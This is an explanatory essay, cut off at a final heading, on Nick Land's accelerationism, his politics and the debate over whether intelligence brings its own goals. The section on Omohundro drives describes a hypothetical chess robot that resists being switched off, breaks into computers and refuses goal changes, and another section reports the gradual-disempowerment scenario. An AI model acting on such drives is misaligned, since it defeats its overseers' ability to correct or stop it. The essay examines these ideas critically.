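# Nick Land's accelerationism and the value of a future without humans

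## Who is Nick Land and what is accelerationism?

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher and the main theorist of accelerationism, the view that people should intensify, or at least leave unchecked, the self-reinforcing growth of capitalism and technology. Land regards markets and machines as a single process, techno-capital, and expects it to produce an intelligence that no longer needs humans. He welcomes this outcome, though many people who predict something similar fear it. His critics answer that growth and intelligence matter because of what they do for someone, and that Land mistakes a means for an end. The dispute involves older questions in moral philosophy, including whether a world without humans could be good and whether a person who consistently prefers such a world is making a mistake.

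### From Warwick to Shanghai

Land took a doctorate at the University of Essex in 1987, with a thesis on Martin Heidegger's reading of the Austrian poet Georg Trakl, and went on to teach philosophy at the University of Warwick. Vincent Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026), published in the magazine Aeon, describes him as a charismatic and unconventional teacher who reworked Kant, Nietzsche and the French writer Georges Bataille to his own ends. Land's only book from this period, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), is about Bataille. Colleagues disagreed sharply about him. According to the editors' introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of his writings, he provoked "both adulation and execration", annoying the orthodox with his attacks on phenomenology and deconstruction and losing the support of the left through his contempt for academic critique.

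In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, another Warwick philosopher, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). Its members mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, dance music, the occult and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9 came out of this circle. In a 1994 BBC documentary, Land said that societies, companies and computers were all moving from central command towards flat networks. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, an article based on an autumn 2025 interview, points out that any issue of Wired carried similar predictions. His essays were stranger. "Machinic Desire" (1993) presents the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources.

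Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, suffered a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and later settled in Shanghai. He returned to public view as a far-right writer, mostly on a blog called Xenosystems, which went offline in 2022 and came out as a book two years later. His earliest essays attack capitalism and imperialism, but Lê finds the same motive in his early and late work, a wish to break people of the habit of treating reality as though it revolved around them. Around 1988 Land thought a revolutionary uprising would do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalist technology, eventually leading to a machine superintelligence, would do it better.

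Disappointment was also a factor. The CCRU had expected an upheaval in the late 1990s, and Land told a journalist in 1995 that it would begin the following year. Instead, the dotcom crash came, followed by social networks, which tied people more firmly to their offline identities. Compact reports that Land came to blame the progressive left for holding the process back. It seemed to him to be still advancing in China.

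### Land's politics

Land joined neoreaction, a movement that grew up on right-wing blogs around Curtis Yarvin, an American who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Its best-known text is Land's series of essays, *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). Land argues that elected politicians hold power only briefly, so they have a strong incentive to spend what their successors would otherwise inherit, and voters reward them for it. He concludes that democracy makes a whole society care less about the future. He writes that for committed neoreactionaries, democracy is "doom itself". The remedy he takes from Yarvin is a state run as a company, with shareholders, a board and a chief executive. Residents would be customers with no vote, free to leave if they disliked the service.

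Land is just as explicit about race. In his essays, he treats stereotypes as mostly accurate and entertains the idea of inherited differences in intelligence between classes and in temperament between peoples. Jordan Carroll's *Speculative Whiteness*, a study of science fiction and the far right, argues that Land bases his portrayal of "the masses" on white supremacist stereotypes (stupid, violent, oversexed) and shares white nationalists' hostility to Black people. Carroll adds that Land, unlike a doctrinaire white nationalist, would admit prosperous East Asians to his elite. Land also rejects Nazism, but his objection in *The Dark Enlightenment* is that a movement devoted to racial purity gives up modernity and so loses to its rivals. In 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where Land had been teaching, ended its relationship with him over tweets it considered intolerant of Muslims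 and immigrants. Spike Art Magazine accuses him of "rampant antisemitism".

Land's political views neither prove nor refute his claims about capital and intelligence. He opposes democracy largely because he thinks it slows techno-capital down, but a reader could accept his whole account of techno-capital and conclude that democracy is worth defending for exactly that reason. His racial claims are even less connected to that account, since predicting that machines will outgrow humanity doesn't require ranking human groups. Readers who find his politics repellent have good reason to check his premises carefully, but they would still need to identify a false premise to refute his argument.

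### Where the idea came from

The passage accelerationists cite most often is in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe capitalism as a force that dissolves fixed social codes, a process they call deterritorialization. For instance, food was once tied to subsistence and sex to marriage, and the market turns both into commodities that can serve any number of new desires. But the market has to put a price on whatever it frees from the old codes, so it keeps imposing a new order and then dissolving that one too.

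One revolutionary response to capitalism was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised. Deleuze and Guattari raised the opposite possibility, that the way out was to go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process". They took the phrase from Nietzsche, who had written of speeding up the levelling of European man. Compact calls this a left-wing heresy, and Deleuze and Guattari did hope that capitalism's dissolving tendencies would carry people beyond capitalism. Land also called for acceleration, but he dropped that hope. In his essays of the 1990s, it is capitalism itself that must be freed, from the "human security system".

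Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), writing that the English poor who went into the mines and factories enjoyed the ruin of their bodies and the break-up of their villages and families. He invited readers to spit on him for saying so. The claim is a provocation with no historical evidence behind it, but in his theory it undermines a familiar argument against capitalism. If people's desires are already at work inside the system, a critic cannot easily argue that the system frustrates some unspoiled human want.

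The name came much later from an opponent, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. Noys used "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for French thinkers of this kind, and summed up their attitude to capitalism as "the worse the better". Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) traces the word slightly further back, to a group of bloggers in the late 2000s who were asking why capitalism seemed to be speeding up while wages and culture stood still. Land did not use the word for his own philosophy in the 1990s, but he later accepted it. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he tells readers to make up their minds quickly, because the theory predicts that they will be too slow to deal with it.

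The word now covers at least four different things:

- Land's version holds that techno-capital should run without restraint, whether or not human beings survive it.
- Left accelerationism, which Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek launched with a manifesto in 2013, wants to take over the technology that capitalism has built, automation included, and use it to get beyond capitalism.
- Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wants AI and other technology as fast as possible, usually on the ground that this is good for people.
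- White supremacists use the word for terrorism that aims to bring down the state and start a race war, as the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, did in 2019.

Williams and Srnicek, who represent the left version, urged the left to recover an accelerationist tendency that it had suppressed, as Cunningham reports in *A Marxist Heresy*. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc to a May 2022 post by a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", and several people replied to ask what it was. Specialists can be confused about accelerationism too. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines the movement as one that embraces technology in order to break through to a postcapitalist future, and on that basis finds few accelerationists left. This definition fits Williams and Srnicek well but leaves out Land, who does not want to get beyond capitalism.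 From here on, accelerationism without a qualifier means the view in the opening sentence, of which Land's is the most extreme form.

### Feedback and goals

The arguments for and against Land rely heavily on two distinctions. The first, from cybernetics, is between negative and positive feedback. A system has feedback when its output affects what it does next. In negative feedback, that effect opposes the change that caused it. The usual example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms, so the temperature stays near its setting. In positive feedback, the effect adds to the change. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the speaker plays it louder, the microphone picks up the louder noise, and within a second or so the sound becomes a howl. "Positive" does not mean "good" here. A bank run is also positive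 feedback, since each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing their money.

Positive feedback does not always run away. Suppose that each trip round the loop returns *g* times the signal that went in. A first nudge of size 1 then adds up to

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

With *g* at one half, the total approaches 2. With *g* at 1.1, the total grows without limit, and after fifty trips the returning signal is about 117 times the original nudge. A small change in *g* that crosses 1 switches the loop between a fixed boost and runaway growth, which is why taking a step back with the microphone is enough to stop the howl. Real loops also meet limits as they grow. The loudspeaker has a maximum volume, and the bank runs out of cash.

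Land thinks of techno-capital as a positive feedback loop in which technology raises profits and profits pay for more technology. Political and social institutions supply the negative feedback. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he describes modern history as an S-curve, in which industrial growth takes off and democratic claims on its product then flatten it. His politics are in effect a proposal to remove this negative feedback. Whether the loop would then run away is an empirical question, and calling it positive feedback does not settle it.

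The second distinction is between instrumental goals, which people want because they help them get something else, and terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. If a woman saves money for a train ticket so that she can see her sister in another city, the money and the ticket are instrumental goals, and seeing her sister is a terminal goal. A rough test is to imagine getting the end without the means. If her sister turned up at her door that morning, she would no longer want the ticket.

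Many things are valued both as a means and for their own sake, as gardening is by someone who enjoys the work and also wants the vegetables. A goal can also shift from one kind to the other over time. A miser first wants money for what it can buy, but ends up going cold and hungry to avoid spending it. Most people want economic growth or cleverer machines as a means to something else, like the train ticket. The complaint against Land is that he values them for their own sake, like the sister. He would reply that human purposes never had the privileged place that the complaint assumes, so these examples alone do not settle the disagreement.

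### Why people are reading Land again

For most of his career Land had a small following, strongest among artists, musicians and bloggers. That changed in the autumn of 2025, when the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson devoted much of an episode to him. Carlson's guest, the occult researcher Conrad Flynn, said that AI developers were trying to summon demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* credits the programme with unexpectedly making Land better known. The Financial Times and Tablet ran long articles on Land around the same time, and The New Yorker has published a profile of him.

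It is harder to say how much influence Land has, though there are some signs of it among investors. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, notes that the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. In October 2025, Andreessen's firm gave part of a podcast, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, to Land and billed him as the Valley's favourite philosopher of the Dark Enlightenment. These examples show that people in the industry know his name, but they are poor evidence that anyone builds AI differently because of him. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" whether his influence was as large as Flynn claimed and that he was not in regular contact with anyone in the Valley.

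Academic readers have also returned to Land. Lê's book *Unknown Lands: Decoding Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy* is dated 2025, but Hurst (2026) says in *Land Down Under*, a report from the book's Melbourne launch, that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, well before the present wave of interest. In the Aeon essay of June 2026, Lê argues that the terrorists and the technology investors have both misunderstood accelerationism, which began as "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Legal Theory Blog's *Rawlinson on Nick Land's Transcendental-Materialist Jurisprudence* (December 2026) announced a paper on Land's philosophy of law by Harry Rawlinson, a legal scholar at Bristol and Exeter.

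The obvious cause of the revival is AI. In 1993 a superintelligence that would push humanity aside was science fiction, but governments now discuss the possibility as a policy issue. Land gave Compact a stranger explanation. He said that people who worry about his ideas spreading to Silicon Valley have the causation backwards, because the machines were coming anyway and his 1990s essays were an early effect of their approach.

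## Why does Land think capital will outgrow human beings?

Land's view that the machines were coming anyway rests on an argument about competition. He never sets it out in steps, and he wrote much of it in the slang of 1990s science fiction. His essays and blog posts nonetheless support something like this:

1. Techno-capital feeds itself: better machines raise profits, and profits pay for better machines.
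2. Competition favours whoever puts the most back into production, so firms, cities and states that spend more on other things fall behind.
3. In time, the organisations that survive treat production as an end, whatever their founders wanted it for.
4. People have a place in this process only while they do some of the work more cheaply than machines can, and one day they won't.
5. Nobody can stop the process for long, because all the competitors would have to stop together.
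6. Techno-capital will therefore outgrow human beings and go on without them.

Land concludes both that techno-capital will outgrow people and that it will go on without them. The second claim is much stronger, because people's share of the world's wealth could shrink towards nothing while they lived as comfortably as before. Land moves quickly from the first claim to the second, and his argument is weakest there.

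### A process that nobody runs

In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land writes that the techno-capital loop "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host". "Teleoplexy" (2014), a more technical essay, starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who saw capital as a detour on the way to consumption. A man who catches fish with his hands can eat less for a week while he weaves a net, and then catch far more. If he eats the extra fish, the net was a means to dinner. But if he trades them for a bigger net, then for a boat, then for a yard that builds boats, his catch keeps growing while he eats no more than before. Land thinks that whole economies are drifting the same way, putting their gains into more capital instead of consumption.

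Capitalism can have a direction even if nobody directs it. When biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, they only mean that animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Land uses the word "teleoplexy" for a similar kind of purpose in the economy. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, summarises Land's capitalism as a process that treats people as instruments of its own expansion. No one has to intend this, so long as the firms that expand fastest crowd out the rest.

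Land thinks the price system does what a brain would do. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices bring together knowledge that no single person has, about what is scarce, what sells and what a machine could do more cheaply. In "Teleoplexy", Land imagines a market that uses this knowledge to find the quickest route to its own automation. But prices also depend on what people will pay for. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê points out that Ludwig von Mises, an economist both men admire, refused to see the market as an autonomous machine and traced it back to individual people's decisions. If Mises is right, human purposes are involved at every stage of the process, however little control anyone has over the overall result.

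Land answered this in "Machinic Desire", an essay in *Fanged Noumena*. He thinks human ownership has become a formality. A nurse with a pension owns tiny shares of several thousand companies and directs none of them, and the managers who vote her shares compete on returns. But the nurse eventually retires and spends the money on heating, holidays and her grandchildren. Household consumption accounts for about two-thirds of American output. Land doesn't deny this. He complains to Lê that people treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the proceeds on other things when they could reinvest them. So the boatyard economy is at most a tendency, and people have mostly resisted it.

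### How means become ends

Competition could strengthen the tendency even if everyone would rather consume. Suppose two cotton mills earn equal profits. One owner builds a country house and pays his workers a little extra, while the other buys faster looms. Ten years later, the mill with the new looms sells cloth for less than it costs its rival to make, and the owner of the country house has to buy faster looms too or close. The survivor may like country houses just as much, but his tastes no longer affect how he runs the mill. Lê calls this means-ends reversal, in which something people first wanted as a means becomes the end that everything else serves. He adds that competition also determines what counts as an improvement, because the better loom is the one that lets its owner undersell the rest.

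Land discusses the reversal in "Monkey Business", a blog post answering Michael Anissimov, a fellow neoreactionary who had said the economy ought to serve something beyond itself. Land replies that in modern societies, tools come to replace the purposes people made them for. The only alternative he sees is the pursuit of status and mates that evolution built into apes, and he calls defending it "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity". On his account, capitalism has spread by giving apes more of what they already wanted. Shoppers get cars and clothes to show off in, and their money pays for more machines.

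This leaves out much of what people do. A woman who learns the cello at sixty, with no prospect of an audience, is neither accumulating capital nor competing for a mate. Even if her love of music goes back to courtship among apes, Land can't consistently dismiss it for that reason, because curiosity and reasoning also evolved and he doesn't dismiss them.

Critics of capitalism have long described the reversal as a disaster, and Land largely accepts their description. In "Teleoplexy", he restates their case in lurid terms, as a rebellion of tools that has turned every natural purpose upside down. But he rejects their assumption that the older purposes had an authority that entitles people to demand them back.

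Another post, "Hell-Baked", extends the argument from the economy to all of nature. Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that intelligence and every other ability exist because countless less successful creatures died. He calls this social Darwinism and sees no limit to what selection can do to human beings. But selection produced the malaria parasite as well as the human brain, so surviving it can't be what makes a thing valuable. The past cruelty of the process also doesn't show that it has to continue. Land thinks abilities decay once the pressure relaxes, but people could notice and treat a decline that takes many generations.

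### The invasion from the future

The argument so far explains why production might stop serving people, but not why it would stop needing them. "Machinic Desire" fills this gap with a theory about the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. He suggested that the first things to evolve were crystals in clay, which copied their own patterns as they grew. Some of these crystals began to use carbon molecules, the forerunners of DNA. The molecules were better at copying, gradually took over the work, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought something similar was happening again, now that information passes between generations through culture and machines as well as genes. In Land's version, people are in the position of the clay, and capital will eventually no longer need them.

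Cairns-Smith's theory is only one of several about how life began. If it is true, clay lost its role in heredity but remains one of the most common materials on earth.

"Meltdown", a 1994 essay that also appears in *Fanged Noumena*, gives an economic version of the argument. Employers bring in a machine wherever it costs less than a wage, and each job lost makes the process less dependent on people. Land writes that man is a "problem, drag" to capital, and that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The essay also contains a timetable of turning points: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before it, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continues, the gaps add up to 512 years, so the series ends in 2012. Land may have meant the timetable as theatre, but it failed as a forecast.

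Land also describes capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. d'Ancona calls the idea of time behind this "near-mystical", but part of it has an ordinary meaning. Expecting a future AI can help to bring it about. A company with nothing to sell can raise billions because investors expect it to build a thinking machine. It spends the money on engineers and chips, which make the expectation more likely to come true. "Teleoplexy" makes the point in financial terms, arguing that values that exist only as estimates acquire power over what people do now.

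This translation loses part of Land's meaning. In the plain version, the causes are beliefs that people hold today, and such beliefs can be wrong, as investors learned when the dotcom bubble burst. Land's phrase suggests that the future machine already exists and is assembling itself, so it cannot fail to arrive. He still talks this way, telling Lê that capitalism "has already taken the future and is flowing back to us". The plain version also implies that investors and engineers could have acted differently, whereas Land wrote as he did to stop readers from thinking that such people direct history. Putting him into everyday English therefore means taking a side against him. But he offers no evidence for the stronger reading, so the case for inevitability has to rest on competition instead.

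### Two lineages

A small calculation shows how far competition can take the argument. Call any line of organisations that continues itself a lineage: a firm and its successors, say, or a state. Two lineages start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% in each period. The other spends a little on human needs and grows by 9%. After *t* periods, the faster lineage is larger by a factor of

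(1.10 / 1.09)*ᵗ*

which doubles about every 76 periods.

| Periods | Faster : slower | Slower lineage's share of the total | Size of slower lineage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 : 1 | 29% | about 5,500 |
| 500 | 96 : 1 | 1% | about 5 billion billion |

A difference of one percentage point in growth rate, sustained for long enough, reduces the more humane lineage to a negligible share of the total. This part of Land's case is sound, and it requires no malice or plan. But the last column of the table shows that the slower lineage shrinks only as a share. In absolute terms it grows far beyond its starting size, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think it is harmed.

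Land needs a further premise to get from a small human share to extinction, and the obvious one is that both lineages depend on something finite. No real economy can grow five billion billion times over on one planet. Suppose that the total stops growing at 1,000 units of land and energy, and that the faster lineage keeps its relative advantage. As people's share falls from 29% to 1%, their holdings fall from 290 units to 10. If they need 50 units to feed themselves, they die out somewhere between those two points. The faster lineage can cause this just by outbidding people for farmland and electricity, without attacking anyone.

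Even that isn't enough, because owners don't have to sell. A people with secure title to 50 units could refuse every offer and live on them indefinitely. In another context, Land tells Lê that ordinary property exists by permission of whatever political power stands above it, and that libertarians deceive themselves when they forget this. Yarvin calls property that needs nobody's permission "sovereign property". By this reasoning, the slower lineage is safe only while some power has the strength and motive to protect it. The full argument therefore requires growth at different rates, finite resources and a failure of protection, but Land argues at length only for the growth.

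A levy would change the result. If an authority takes a tenth of the faster lineage's gains in each period and spends it on human needs, the faster lineage also grows by 9%, and the two stay equal. If the authority instead gives the money to the slower lineage to invest, a twentieth is enough, and both grow by 9.5%. The levy is lighter if it starts late. Once the ratio has reached 96 to 1, transferring about one ten-thousandth of the faster lineage's wealth in each period would hold it there. By then, however, the slower lineage has only 1% of the resources, so it has little power to insist on the transfer.

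The levy also has to reach every lineage, because a third that escapes it and keeps growing by 10% will leave the other two behind on the original schedule. Much therefore depends on whether competitors can bind one another, and on whether the faster lineage still needs people, who could then bargain over what they provide.

### Does capital still need people?

Land's critics on the left mostly think that capital does need human beings. Noys argued in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that accelerationists wish away a contradiction Marx had found in capitalism. Employers keep replacing workers with machines, yet their profits come from the workers. This argument persuades only readers who accept that labour is the source of all economic value, which Land does not. He tells Lê that Marx unintentionally showed the labour theory of value to be absurd by working it out in full. A more modest version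 of Noys's point survives, because somebody has to mend the machines and buy what they make. But whether that somebody must be human depends on what machines can do, which has been changing.

Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU, made a different objection. In *Terminator vs Avatar* (2012), he says that Land kept the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory in which capitalism dissolves the old order, but dropped the half in which it keeps imposing a new one. Fisher concludes that capitalism cannot eventually discard its human face. Land's response to such readings is that what Deleuze and Guattari wanted is "France's problem". That is a fair reply about interpretation, but Fisher also observes that near-monopolies dominate actual capitalism. This counts against Land's premise about competition, because a firm without serious rivals is under less pressure to reinvest.

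Marx hoped to keep capitalism's soaring productivity while removing the system of private profit that he thought held it back. In *The Fragile Absolute* (2000), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek replied that this system also drove the productivity, so removing it would end the productivity too. The same reply works against Land, who wants to clear away courts, regulators and welfare states because he sees them as friction. Capital needs some of these institutions to keep growing. Without courts to enforce contracts, few people would lend, and without deposit insurance there would be more bank runs. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, presents the climate crisis as a physical limit on his technological singularity. It also finds contradictions in his philosophy that cast doubt on whether capital can break away from human subjects.

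These objections apply to a capitalism that runs on human work, so the case for Land gets stronger as that changes. A September 2026 essay in e-flux on *Exocapitalism*, a recent book, says that capital is increasingly indifferent to sustaining organic life and favors software, which involves fewer workers and fixed costs. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who dread this outcome, give more careful support in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They suggest that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but also because these institutions cannot function without people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and conscripts can refuse to fire.

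AI could remove this need one job at a time, without a rebellion or a sudden takeover. Changes in one institution would also speed up changes in the others. A company that no longer needs workers has more money for lobbying, and a government funded by taxes on such companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence, and perhaps their means of living. Their argument explains how the protections people rely on could fail, which Land leaves out. Unlike Land, they treat this outcome as a danger that people might still avert by measuring their own loss of influence and strengthening the institutions that answer to them.

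The share of US national income that goes to workers has drifted down since about 1970, which fits the beginning of such a story but is weak evidence for Land. The rest of the income goes to shareholders, landlords, the self-employed and the tax office, among others, rather than to machines. A smaller share of a growing economy can also still be a larger income, as it was for the slower lineage. Kulveit and colleagues would find the trend more worrying than an economist might, because they care about bargaining power, and workers who earn a smaller share of the total have less of it to withhold.

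### Can anyone steer?

Land gives two reasons for thinking that nobody can stop capital from outgrowing human beings. The first is that people struggle to agree on joint action. He tells Lê that capitalism is basically "the exploitation of the coordination problem", and he traces its beginnings to the rival city states of northern Italy. A military engineer whom one city turned away could take his invention to the next, and the city that bought it gained an advantage over its neighbours, so none of them could refuse for long. The second is that people have less and less time to decide. Land argues that accelerating change keeps shortening this time, although people assume they will always have as long as before, until institutions can only react.

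Rules made in advance get round part of the second difficulty. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, without a committee having to meet. Reaching agreement is a more serious difficulty, but Land's own examples show people overcoming it. He says the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" until foreign powers humiliated the country for a century, and he fears that a China without rivals would shut it down again. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes a passage from *The Thirst for Annihilation* in which Land already says that politics has always restrained competition. For some years it even seemed to him that politics was destroying capitalism altogether. In "Teleoplexy" he also allows that a state, or a project to build a "friendly AI", might abort the development.

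Land's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than he needs, that restraint breaks down when a competitor who isn't bound by it can profit from ignoring it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with the opposite sympathies, reached much the same view in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), and Scott Alexander later popularized the worry in "Meditations on Moloch". Bostrom imagines beings that spend part of their time on music, jokes, love and parenthood. They lose ground to others that only work and multiply, and nothing in evolution guarantees that the pleasures survive. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a tyranny. It could change the terms of competition with taxes and subsidies, as the levy does for the two lineages. So Land and Bostrom agree on how the process works and largely on what could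 stop it, but they disagree about whether stopping it would be good.

A singleton would also be dangerous, since nobody outside it could correct it if it turned out badly. Partial agreements sometimes work without a singleton. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country did. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) makes a similar but more general case for constraints that keep a society able to correct its course even when no one is in charge of it.

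Lê tries to defend the claim of inevitability by suggesting that the outcome is fixed and politics can only speed it up or slow it down. Land agrees, and compares this to the Calvinist puzzle of how people can act freely when God has already decided everything. The comparison is apt because a doctrine like this is very hard to test. If every slowdown counts as a delay and every advance as confirmation, no event could count against it. And if people can keep renewing a delay, they have in effect stopped the process.

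A company has little hope of steering technological development alone. If one AI laboratory delayed training its next model while its rivals carried on, they would catch up or pull ahead, and the technology would arrive at nearly the same time. This sort of restraint is no more promising on Bostrom's reasoning than on Land's. A law that bound every leading laboratory would be a fairer test of whether anyone can steer development, although a national law would not bind foreign competitors.

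### Would inevitability make it good?

Even if Land is right about everything so far and the outcome is certain, whether it is good remains an open question. Every patient will die, but doctors do not conclude that they should want their patients to die. They work to give them another ten years of life, or an easier death, because when and how an inevitable event happens can matter a great deal.

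Nobody has a duty to prevent an inevitable outcome or to help bring it about, so inevitability supports neither protest nor accelerationism. If people can change only when the outcome arrives, Land needs to explain why sooner is better. In his 2017 essay, he quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx says he favours free trade because it hastens the social revolution. Marx thought the revolution was coming anyway, but he wanted it sooner because he expected it to free the workers. Land keeps the call for acceleration without that reason, and the claim that the outcome is inevitable doesn't give him another.

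At times he writes as though the process could justify itself. "The process is not to be critiqued," he says in the same essay, because it is itself the critique. Triple Ampersand objects that this makes whatever wins right because it wins. The standard is also far too lenient. A tumour outgrows the tissue around it by diverting resources to its own expansion, much as the faster lineage does, and nobody counts that growth in its favour.

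Land may not be making this mistake. Lê mentions that academics often ask him whether Land is actually for accelerationism, and that he tends to dismiss the question as beside the point for a philosopher in Kant's tradition. Land replies, "Totally." If he is agreeing with Lê, the argument is only a forecast, and a reader could accept every step and still think the future it describes would be a catastrophe. To welcome that future, Land needs a separate claim about what is worth wanting, and he relies on one about intelligence.

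## Does intelligence bring its own goals?

Land thinks intelligence has a goal of its own. In his view, a mind that keeps getting cleverer ends up wanting only to get cleverer still. Many people who worry about AI think instead that a brilliant machine could want something no human would care about, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If they are right, techno-capital could keep growing and produce nothing but paperclips, which even Land would consider a stupid outcome.

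### Possible minds and likely minds

The second view is called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes along which possible minds can vary, so that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate more digits of pi. It could understand why people found this absurd and carry on regardless, much as a chemist can know more about lung disease than most doctors and still work for a tobacco company.

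The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is talking about which minds are logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal might be hard in practice.

Even if a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, it would be enough for Land's forecast if the process that produces powerful minds weeded such minds out. Similarly, a chess grandmaster who only wants to lose could exist, since losing in an interesting way takes about as much skill as winning, but that player would be very unlikely to reach the world championship because tournaments promote players who win.

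Some people on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of this debate, defend the stronger thesis that a superintelligence with a petty or bizarre goal would be no harder to build than any other. Bostrom also goes beyond saying that such a machine is possible, and guesses that one devoted to computing pi would be easier to build than one with human values. That was a natural guess in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. Today's language models learn their habits from an enormous quantity of human writing, so a machine whose only goal is to compute pi no longer looks like the default.

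### Omohundro drives

Both sides agree that clever machines with very different goals would share some habits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these habits in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and they are now named after him. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other people's. It would also gain from improving its own program. This behaviour follows from the goal of playing chess and some ability to plan, without anyone building in greed or a fear of death.

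Omohundro also expects such a machine to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off by his own standards. Rivals can exploit this to take his money, so a machine that could inspect itself would have a reason to remove such preferences before a rival noticed them.

Another drive is to keep one's goals. If the chess robot let somebody change its goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess, which would be a disaster by its present standards. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A machine might have a strange goal about its own goals, it might delete part of a goal that took up too much memory, or it might give itself a real desire for revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom's list of exceptions is similar, but he considers this drive in a sense even more basic than survival,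 since a program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive.

These drives are tendencies, and Omohundro expects them only where nobody has taken steps to counteract them. They also don't depend on evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, reports an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that machines will have no urge to dominate because natural selection did not make them. But the chess robot did not evolve either, and it still has a reason to resist being switched off.

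### Land's reply

Land accepts the drives and uses them against orthogonality. In his blog post "Against Orthogonality", quoted at length in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he writes that Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has only ever produced terminal values through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of instrumental ones. This extends the means-ends reversal he sees in capitalism to all of nature. Any other kind of final purpose would have to come from outside nature, and Land thinks nobody with scientific integrity can look for one there.

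Land is probably right about where many human goals came from. People like sweet things because sugar helped keep their ancestors alive, but they still like them when the sweetener has no calories. Parental love helped spread the parents' genes, but adoptive parents love children who don't carry their genes.

But the ends that nature has made this way include sweetness, gossip, babies' faces and the view from a hilltop, as well as survival and resources. Some of them regularly override the Omohundro drives, as when a parent dies saving a child. If nature makes ends by exaggerating means, it has exaggerated many different means, and that variety fits Bostrom's view better than Land's.

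Land's list of drives also leaves out the drive to keep one's goals, mentioning only self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. Suppose an engineer offers the chess robot a modification that would make it love intelligence more than chess. The robot will judge the offer by how much chess would result, and will refuse if it expects less. So a machine that followed all the Omohundro drives would resist the change that Land expects it to undergo.

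Land doubts that an advanced mind could be so unreflective. In another post, "Stupid Monsters", he argues that thinking at that level involves working on oneself, so a superintelligence would examine its goals as well as its methods. His example is evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes, though they now do much else besides. In *Book Review Xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is sympathetic to Land but does not find this a strong argument against the possibility of a paperclip maker. Taylor notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses the same fact about evolution to explain why it is hard to give a machine the goal its makers intend. A mind can also examine a goal and keep it. A mother who learns the evolutionary explanation of her love for her son does not usually love him any less.

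### The argument from selection

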